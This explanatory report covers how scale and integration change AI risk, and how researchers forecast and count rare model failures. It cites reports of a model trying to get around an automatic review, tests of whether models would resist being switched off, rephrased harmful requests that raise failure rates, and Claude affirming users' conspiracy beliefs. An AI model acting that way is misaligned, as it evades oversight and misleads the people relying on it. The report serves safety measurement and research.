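# How Scale of Use and Integration into Work Change the Risks of AI Capabilities

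## What changes when an AI capability moves from a test into everyday use?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do when given the task, such as finding a flaw in a computer program or summarising a patient's medical record. Developers and outside researchers test for capabilities before a system goes on sale, and much of the debate about AI risk focuses on the results. The harm a system does also depends on factors outside the test: how many people use it, what they do with its output, and whether anyone checks that output before it takes effect. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, now has more than a billion weekly users, and many companies have connected similar systems to their own files and software. This kind of growth can increase the total harm from a capability even if the capability itself hasn't changed. It can also reduce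 harm where the system makes fewer mistakes than whatever people relied on before.

### One capability in three settings

Suppose a language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to produce text, summarises patient records well but leaves out something important, such as a penicillin allergy, once in every 500 records.

Researchers could establish that figure with a benchmark. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, defines benchmarks as standardised tests or metrics for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, which the designers choose to represent real use. Here the fixed set might be 1,000 old records, each with a reference summary by a physician. The model would make about two serious omissions, which the researchers would record without any patient being harmed.

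Suppose a company now offers the model as a chatbot that doctors may consult. This is deployment, which means making a system available for real use by the public, customers or people inside an organisation. The scale of deployment is the amount of use over a stated period, measured in users, queries, decisions or actions. If 1,000 doctors each summarise one record on each of 250 working days, the scale is 250,000 summaries a year, and about 500 of them will lack something important. Several things still reduce the chance that an omission will harm a patient. The doctor chose to consult the chatbot, probably had a question in mind, and has the full record open in another window.

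A hospital could instead build the model into its records software, so that a summary appears at the top of every file. The emergency nurse and the pharmacist read it because it is there, and next month's summary may draw on this month's. Integration is the degree to which a system has become part of a routine, so that its output feeds decisions or actions without a separate choice to consult it. It tends to raise exposure, the number of people or processes that a failure could reach. Exposure was zero on the benchmark, but in the hospital it includes everyone who later treats the patient. If the model tends to drop allergies from one type of file, it also includes every patient with a file of that type. Severity, which is separate from exposure, is how much harm one failure does. A missing allergy could cause anything from a moment's confusion to a death.

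The capability is the same in all three settings, but the failure rate (the share of uses in which the system does something harmful or wrong) may differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared safety scores across test formats and found differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points, with some models affected far more than others. A failure rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up. It also needs a unit, such as failures per record or per day. One omission per 500 records is about one every two years for a doctor who summarises one record each working day, and about four a day for a hospital group that summarises 2,000 records a day.

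### The basic formula

A simple product ties these terms together:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × severity

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. The hospital group's 2,000 summaries a day add up to 730,000 a year, of which 1,460 omit something important. If one omission in a hundred leads to an injury, and each injury adds ten days to the patient's hospital stay, then severity is a tenth of a day per omission, averaged over all omissions, including those that cause no injury. The expected harm is 146 hospital days a year.

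Bengio and colleagues describe risk management as identifying and assessing risks and reducing their likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on both the failure rate per use and the number of uses, but a benchmark can measure only the rate. If a developer halves the failure rate while use grows fourfold, each use is safer but the total harm doubles.

The 146 days are also a gross figure. To find what the system adds, one has to subtract the days that would have been lost without it. If junior doctors used to write the summaries and left out something important once in 200 records, the same hospital group would have had 3,650 omissions and 365 extra hospital days. On those numbers the model saves 219 days a year, and the saving grows with use just as the harm does. Some AI companies reason this way about their own products. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies state their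 tolerance for risk in terms of "marginal risk", the amount by which a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The comparison is only as good as the estimate of the old error rate, and few organisations counted their errors before they bought software to do the work.

### Where the formula is too simple

Real use differs from this arithmetic in at least four ways. Failure rates vary between users, people check the output or stop checking it, access to other software makes failures more severe, and failures can occur together.

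Variation between users matters most when the model fails most often where failures do the most harm. For example, a model might summarize a million patient files, of which 99% are short and 1% are the long files of patients with several illnesses. In the short files, it omits something important once in 1,000 cases, and each omission causes one unit of harm. In the long files, it does so once in 20 cases, and each omission causes ten units. The overall failure rate is about 0.15%, and a failure in the average file would cause 1.09 units of harm. Multiplying these averages by a million gives roughly 1,600 units. Adding up the two groups separately gives 5,990, more than three and a half times as much, because the model fails more often on the files where a failure does more harm. Multiplying averages does give the correct total if severity is averaged over actual failures, but nobody has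 that average until failures have occurred and been recorded.

Harm also depends on the share of failures that no one catches. Doctors who compare each summary with the patient's file might catch nine omissions in ten. After a year of good summaries, they may read less closely and catch only five in ten. The harm that reaches patients is then five times as great, even though the model, the number of uses and the failure rate are the same. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The share of uncaught failures can also fall, for instance if the hospital shows the source passage beside each line of the summary.

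The severity of an error depends heavily on what the system can access. If a summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, a person has to act on it before it hurts anyone. If the hospital also gives the model tools to renew prescriptions, the system becomes an agent, an AI system that can itself act by running code, sending messages or changing records. The same omission can then lead to a delivery of penicillin with no human decision in between.

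The formula also leaves out timing. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own software, with a 1% chance of a serious breakdown in any year. There will be ten breakdowns a year on average, and nearly every year will have between three and twenty. Now suppose all 1,000 adopt the same model, which has a single fault with a 1% chance each year of stopping all of them. The average is still ten breakdowns a year, but on average 99 years in 100 will have none, and in the other year every hospital will fail at once, so none can take in another's patients. Failures that tend to occur together because they share a cause are called correlated failures. They leave expected harm unchanged only if the severity of one breakdown does not depend on how many others are happening at the same time, and in a hospital system it does.

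None of these four complications is visible in a capability score, which is part of the reason why harm tracks capability only weakly.

### How large use has become

The number of uses has changed faster than any other term in the formula. On 31 July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI announced that its models reached more than two million businesses and more than one billion active users, up from 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in late February, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The July user figure covers all of the company's products, including the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, which gives users access to outside applications.

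Two months later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion weekly users. Adam Fry, who heads the company's consumer products, gave the same figure for ChatGPT on 2 November, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Its headline says ChatGPT gained 200 million users in two months, so either most of that growth came in September or the figures are imprecise. The figures are the company's own and may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites an OpenAI study which acknowledges that this can happen to people with several accounts, devices or browser cookies. The formula also needs the number of uses, which user counts don't measure. A person who asks for one recipe a week and a person who drafts every email with ChatGPT both count as one user.

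The figures on firms are even weaker. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that by the end of September OpenAI counted 2.5 million companies among the users of its products. This customer count does not show what share of all firms use them, or distinguish a business where a few employees ask the chatbot for advice from one that has rebuilt its claims department around it. OpenAI also counted more than 35 million people a week on ChatGPT Work and Codex, the products closest to integration in the sense above. That is equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so deep use was arguably still a small part of the whole that autumn, though it involved a large number of people.

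Exposure also varies across the world. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also observed that wider adoption across sectors has created more points where something can fail.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that risk depends on the setting as well as the machine is much older than chatbots, but three works brought it into discussions of AI in forms that researchers still use.

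In 2019 most writers on AI risks sorted them into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories look only at the last step in a chain of causes. Their main example was a self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 while Uber was testing it. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The failure lay in how the company, under pressure to impress a new chief executive, had built a working capability into the vehicle.

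Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology changes the incentives of the people around it and how those incentives in turn shape the technology. Their example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and so, on one reading, helped to bring about the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so the formula would give a failure rate of zero and an expected harm of zero. The formula misses this kind of harm, but the structural view also has difficulty with it, because harm without a countable failure is very hard to measure or to attribute to one cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians still dispute the role of the railways.

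*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) adds a case in which scale itself makes a harmless product harmful. The paper sorts society-wide harms from AI by accountability, based on who created the technology, whether they expected a large effect and whether they intended harm. One of its six types covers impacts that are "bigger than expected", illustrated by a hypothetical chatbot that advises people on stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it. The makers then release a free offline version, and more than half of all people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often suggests getting some distance from the source of the stress. A lone user would have let the thought pass, but now groups of friends receive the same advice, find each other considering the same step, and leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial could not have revealed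 this because it had not recruited groups of friends.

In that story, the effect of each use grows with the number of other users. Critch and Russell drew from it a design principle, "scope sensitivity", under which a system should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, the more copies of it are running. A bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in New York's Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies that persuade a million people would cause a terrible crush. Each copy therefore needs a rough count of the others, which requires some communication between them or a human overseer who limits the release. The offline version in the story had neither. The story is fiction, so it shows that such an effect is possible but not that it is common. Critch and Russell also concede that methods for limiting a system's impact had been tried little in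 the real world.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes evaluating AI at three layers: the capability of the system, its interaction with people, and its impact on the wider systems around it. The proposal draws on safety engineering, where analysts had learned that testing each component of a complex system separately does not establish that the whole is safe. In the hospital example, a capability test counts omissions. A study of human interaction would test whether doctors notice them, and for which patients they do not. An evaluation of systemic impact would measure changes in care across the hospital, including effects too small to detect in any one consultation. Researchers can work on all three layers at once, and can often use a result at one layer to decide what to look for at another.

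Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety evaluations they could find up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. A more recent survey gives little reason to think that developers have since filled this gap. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from after release for evidence on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators did better on bias and harmful content. The survey left out effects that depend on where a model is deployed, partly because developers of general models often know too little about the hospitals and offices that will use them to assess such effects.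 Weidinger and colleagues point out that some of these effects may emerge only once a system is in use on a large scale.

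## How can a failure too rare to appear in testing become routine in use?

Pre-release testing misses some harms because it leaves out the groups of people who would cause them, and others only because they are rare and the test is small. A developer may check a model for a given behaviour on a few thousand queries, while users send popular models billions of queries a day. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), events not observed during development are "likely to become prominent in deployment". Ruling out such failures would take a much larger test, so researchers have turned to forecasting them instead.

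### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p. The probability that n uses all go well is that number multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n, which leaves

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of one in a million queries, the formula gives these results:

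| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

If a failure occurs on average once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of never seeing it. Over a billion uses, it will occur about 1,000 times, and the total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent one message a week, such a failure would occur about every eight minutes.

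When failures are correlated, the average number of failures is still n × p, but they arrive in clusters, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives.

Each user still faces a risk of one in a million per query, and for a mild error, such as a garbled recipe, 1,000 cases in a billion queries hardly deserve attention. The total number of failures matters most when a single failure would be a disaster.

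### What a clean test rules out

Testers usually have to work in the other direction, estimating the failure rate p from a run of n tests without a failure. Statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on p at about 3/n. This bound is the value of p at which a run with no failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

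After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A billion uses could bring anything from no failures to 300,000, and the test doesn't show which end of that range is more likely. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests. To be equally confident that a whole deployment would average less than one failure, a developer would need about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses.

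The rule is best known from medicine, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Reviewers of treatments use it when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to AI testing, where another model often judges whether an answer was harmful. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

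Published safety results do not always include such a bound. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a model trained against scheming. By the rule of three, that result excludes only rates above about 1 in 930. The paper also cites OpenAI's safety report on its model GPT-6 Astra, which states that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples.

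They write that "zero is not a rate", and their own example shows the problem with treating it as one. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write a more secure line of code for comparing passwords and other secrets. Two thousand samples each from the original and the trained copy typically contained no failures, so nobody could tell whether the training had helped. The training had helped, but showing this took a few hundred thousand samples. More careful statistics would not have made the small test sufficient. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses an exact method instead of the rule of three, and its lower bound on the rate of harmful answers is still zero when a sample contains none.

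### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the thousandth time, and one query that passed a test may have come closer to failing than another that passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these near misses to predict failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

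The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour consists of one fixed sentence, they can calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities, which takes far less computation.

Given the elicitation probabilities of n queries, Jones and colleagues measure risk in three ways:

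- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the formula from the start of this section with a separate p for each query.

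These measures can differ widely. Suppose each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. The worst-query risk is then 1 in 100,000 and the behaviour frequency is zero, because no query comes near the 50% threshold, yet the aggregate risk is 63%. If one of those queries instead had an elicitation probability of 60%, the worst-query risk would rise to 60% and the behaviour frequency to 1 in 100,000, but the aggregate risk would rise only to 85%.

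To forecast any of the three, one has to know how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries grows. The raw probabilities are awkward to work with because they can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p but squeezes the tiny values together. A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, one in a hundred about −1.5, and one in two about 0.4.

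They then rank the scores. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest score is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern here. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at the high end:

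log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and the slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares, the standard way to draw a line through points.

The last step extends the line. Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share above Q is 1/n, so log(1/n) = aQ + b. Because log(1/n) is the same as −log n,

Q = −(log n + b)/a

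and the formula p = exp(−exp(−Q)) turns the forecast score back into a probability. The original paper prints the equation for Q with the sign of b reversed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version.

For example, suppose the top ten scores among 1,000 test queries lie on a line that rises from −2.6 for the tenth highest to −2.0 for the highest. The score rises by 0.6 between the one-in-100 query and the one-in-1,000 query, so each further factor of ten should add 0.6. The worst of 10,000 queries should then score about −1.4, and the worst of 100,000 about −0.8. A score of −2.0 means that the worst query in the test produced the behaviour about 6 times in 10,000, which a tester could easily miss. The forecast of −0.8 for the worst of 100,000 queries corresponds to a probability of 11%. With the misprinted sign, the same data would give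 a forecast of 99.9%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on query sets small enough for them to calculate the true values. In the misuse tests, a language model wrote up to 100,000 requests on each of 19 topics involving hazardous chemical or biological information. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per topic. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close.

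A simpler method, the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a system that needed more work.

The average error for worst-query risk was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Many of these large errors probably did not matter, because the forecast and the true value were both close to zero, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. But forecasts this imprecise would give little help to a developer who needs to know whether a rate is one in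 a million or one in a billion.

Other tests came closer to real use. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained useful information, the average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the change three times in four. These forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries because sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being switched off, and the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

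The deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at billions of queries, but they did not check because that would require running that many queries.

### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and most realistic behaviours can't be represented by a single fixed sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a small number of samples can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the likeliest word at each step. With 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of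 the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. More sampling also revealed differences between models that had looked equally safe. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on single answers, but its share after 10,000 answers per request was ten percentage points lower.

The 74% is not a failure rate in ordinary use, because all of the requests were harmful by design and few people ask the same question 10,000 times. It does show that a refusal in testing often means a low probability of harm rather than zero.

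Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, to avoid drawing 10,000 answers for every request. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that weakens its refusals. They then sampled answers from this version, which often gives harmful ones, and corrected for the change by weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, an answer that the unsafe version gives one time in ten and the original gives one time in 100,000 counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. The average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure rate. These estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

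Several later methods need even fewer samples or less preparation. Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a copy that has lost its ability to refuse, measure how often blends of different strengths fail, and extend the trend back to the original. On one small model, this took up to 30 times fewer samples than plain counting to identify the prompts that would eventually fail. Reichherzer and colleagues instead exaggerate the difference between a model before and after safety training. In 37 of 41 cases their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, and about 1,000 labelled answers were enough for rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need only the original model, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in failure.

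Most of these methods require access to a model's internal workings or its full word probabilities, which developers have but outside testers of commercial systems usually lack. The methods are also hard to check at very low failure rates, because researchers measure an estimate's accuracy by comparing it with a brute-force count, which is practical only at higher rates. A failure rate of one in ten million is a hundred times lower than the lowest rates at which Reichherzer and colleagues tested their method, but it would still produce 100 failures in a billion uses.

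### When the forecast is too low

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, which summarizes work by Jones and colleagues, compares their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and estimating how cold it is further down. The estimate fails if the temperature changes abruptly below the deepest measurement. Schwarzer and Niekum, in a paper first titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out when a forecast is likely to fail this way by splitting its error into parts with different causes.

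Part of the forecast error is noise from the ranking, which usually pushes the forecast up. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on average the top scores in a sample are somewhat rarer than their ranks suggest, so the fitted line climbs too fast. This would help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. For safety purposes, overestimating is better than underestimating.

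Another part of the error comes from how the highest scores are distributed. The forecast is too low if extreme scores are more common than a straight line implies, and too high if they are less common. The distribution differs from model to model, so no fixed correction will remove this error.

The most serious error arises when the test contains no example of the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for only one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation with a million prompts has a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment with ten billion will include about a hundred. If the evaluation misses them, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted through those scores will greatly underestimate the risk. No forecasting method based on common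 prompts can correct this if the model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on the rare ones.

This problem may be common in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting it as a failure when the model began its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Jones and colleagues had found underestimates only about a third of the time. The difference most likely comes from the source of the prompts. In the misuse tests, one model wrote all the requests on a topic from the same instructions, so they probably resembled one another. Real users write about all sorts of things, and their most troublesome prompts may have little in common with the rest. The result on real prompts is therefore more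 relevant to developers who want to forecast ordinary use, although it comes from one collection of conversations and one mild kind of failure.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast results on the second from results on the first, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The method needs a safeguard, because the training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. Without a safeguard, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 11% to more than 50%. The main experiments also trained on prompts that included the rare attacks, so a developer who has never seen the dangerous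 kind of prompt could not use the procedure as it stands.

### Whether users behave like the test

Even a test set that covers every kind of query will mislead if people use the system differently after release. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to approximate that condition. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write it instead. The underlying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared forecasts made this way with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations.

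The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for the release of GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation was imperfect, for example in how it reproduced the web tools the model could use. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The assumption that the distribution of user requests stays stable therefore seems to hold fairly well for ordinary chat over a few months. It is less secure when a product gains new abilities and people start giving it different work.

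The replay method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

The risk from people who are trying to make a model fail is harder to forecast, because they don't send random queries and they try again after a refusal. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one. Rewording the request can work much faster. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each of their harmful requests 25 times without trying to make the wording deceptive. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the most harmful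 rephrasing. A forecast based on a fixed set of requests would badly underestimate the risk from a user who tries several phrasings.

Developers therefore also search for failures deliberately, which they call red-teaming. A search can find a prompt that random sampling would take years to reach, but it does not show how often the failure will occur. Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare to come up in use and miss others that will. Developers can measure the failure rate most directly after release, because 1,000 failures in a billion uses are enough to estimate it to within about 6%, provided that someone recognises and counts them. Releasing a system to a small group first provides some of that evidence while exposing fewer people.

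## How many people do small failure rates affect in practice?

Once a product has hundreds of millions of users, researchers can count its failures instead of forecasting them. In studies of Google's search summaries, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, small percentages amounted to large totals, but the totals measure different things. The Google study counted wrong answers, and the Claude study counted conversations that could have misled someone. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of a mental health crisis, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

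### Wrong answers in Google search

Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews above many of its ordinary search results. These are short answers that a language model writes from web pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than two billion users and suggests that many of them may not realise a machine wrote the answer.

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often Google's AI overviews are wrong. Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. According to The Star's republication of the Times article, *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), the overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had switched to a newer model. Since Google handles more than five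 trillion searches a year, the article estimated that tens of millions of answers an hour were wrong.

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would produce about 51 million errors an hour. TechSpot gives 57 million, which corresponds to a 10% error rate. Both figures assume that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test questions.

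Many searches produce no overview. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, and 13.7% of them returned one. That share may be too low for searches in general, because half of the trending searches concerned sport and few were questions. Among searches phrased as questions, 64.7% returned an overview. The hourly total depends heavily on which share one uses:

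| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% of overviews are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million |
| 64.7%, as for trending questions | 33 million |
| 50% | 26 million |
| 13.7%, as for all trending searches | 7 million |

*Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports up to 225 billion false summaries a year, which matches the 50% row.

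The 9% figure probably overstates the error rate for ordinary searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had answered wrongly during screening. Google also objected that the questions don't resemble real searches and that some of the benchmark's own answers are wrong. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replied for the start-up that the scores of Google's models change by no more than about three percentage points on a corrected version of the benchmark. This addresses the wrong reference answers, but the questions are no more typical, because the corrected version draws them from the same set.

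Webb also explains that the 91% comes from 1,609 questions for which Oumi could retrieve both an overview and the exact passages the overview cited. When a search showed no overview, Oumi repeated it several times, so the sample may include questions for which Google often shows none. Only 158 questions gave usable results in both rounds. On these, accuracy rose from 89% to 94% as wrong answers fell from about 17 to about 9, a difference small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

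Xu and colleagues checked whether overviews from real trending searches matched the pages they cited, which doesn't establish whether the overviews were true. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. In this comparison, 7.0% of the claims did not appear in the sources, 2.7% contradicted them, and 1.4% concerned points on which the sources disagreed. Oumi had found that about a third of claims lacked support. Its figure was higher probably partly because it compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a fact from elsewhere on the page would have counted as unsupported.

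Counting claims instead of answers also changes the total. The average overview made 13 claims, and about 0.35 claims per overview contradicted a source. If 13.7% of all searches return an overview, Google shows 78 million overviews an hour, containing about 27 million contradicted claims. This total is again in the tens of millions, but it counts individual claims, some of which may be true where the source is wrong.

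These totals don't account for the severity of errors. In one of Oumi's examples, an overview said the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, which is harmless. But a mistake about a drug dose might hurt someone, and overviews appeared on 27% of the trending health searches.

It is also unclear whether people would have been better informed without the overviews. As The Decoder notes, Oumi did not compare them with ordinary search results, which contain errors too. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible on average than those in the first page of results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But they also cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so fewer readers reach a page that might correct a mistake.

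### Conversations that could mislead

Researchers can check the date of an event against a reference work, but they have no such standard for advice about a marriage or a quarrel at work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, therefore looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user in one of three ways. In reality distortion, the user comes away with false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user adopts moral verdicts that don't reflect their own values, and in action distortion, the user acts against those values.

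The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations where distortion was unlikely to be relevant, such as requests for help with code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

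In some severe cases, Claude told users they were right to think relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

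Anthropic reports severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. These rates correspond to roughly 1,150, 700 and 250 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, but the researchers expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

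The word "potential" matters because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the prescriptions and knows more than the patient, so she could override the patient's wishes, but she may not.

The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations, signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%, and none for value judgments. The search covered conversations with moderate potential as well as the much rarer ones with severe potential, so dividing the 0.048% by the 0.076% with severe potential doesn't give the share of severe cases that ended badly. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or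 severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly one in ten of those showed signs that it had happened. For action distortion, the share was about one in fifty.

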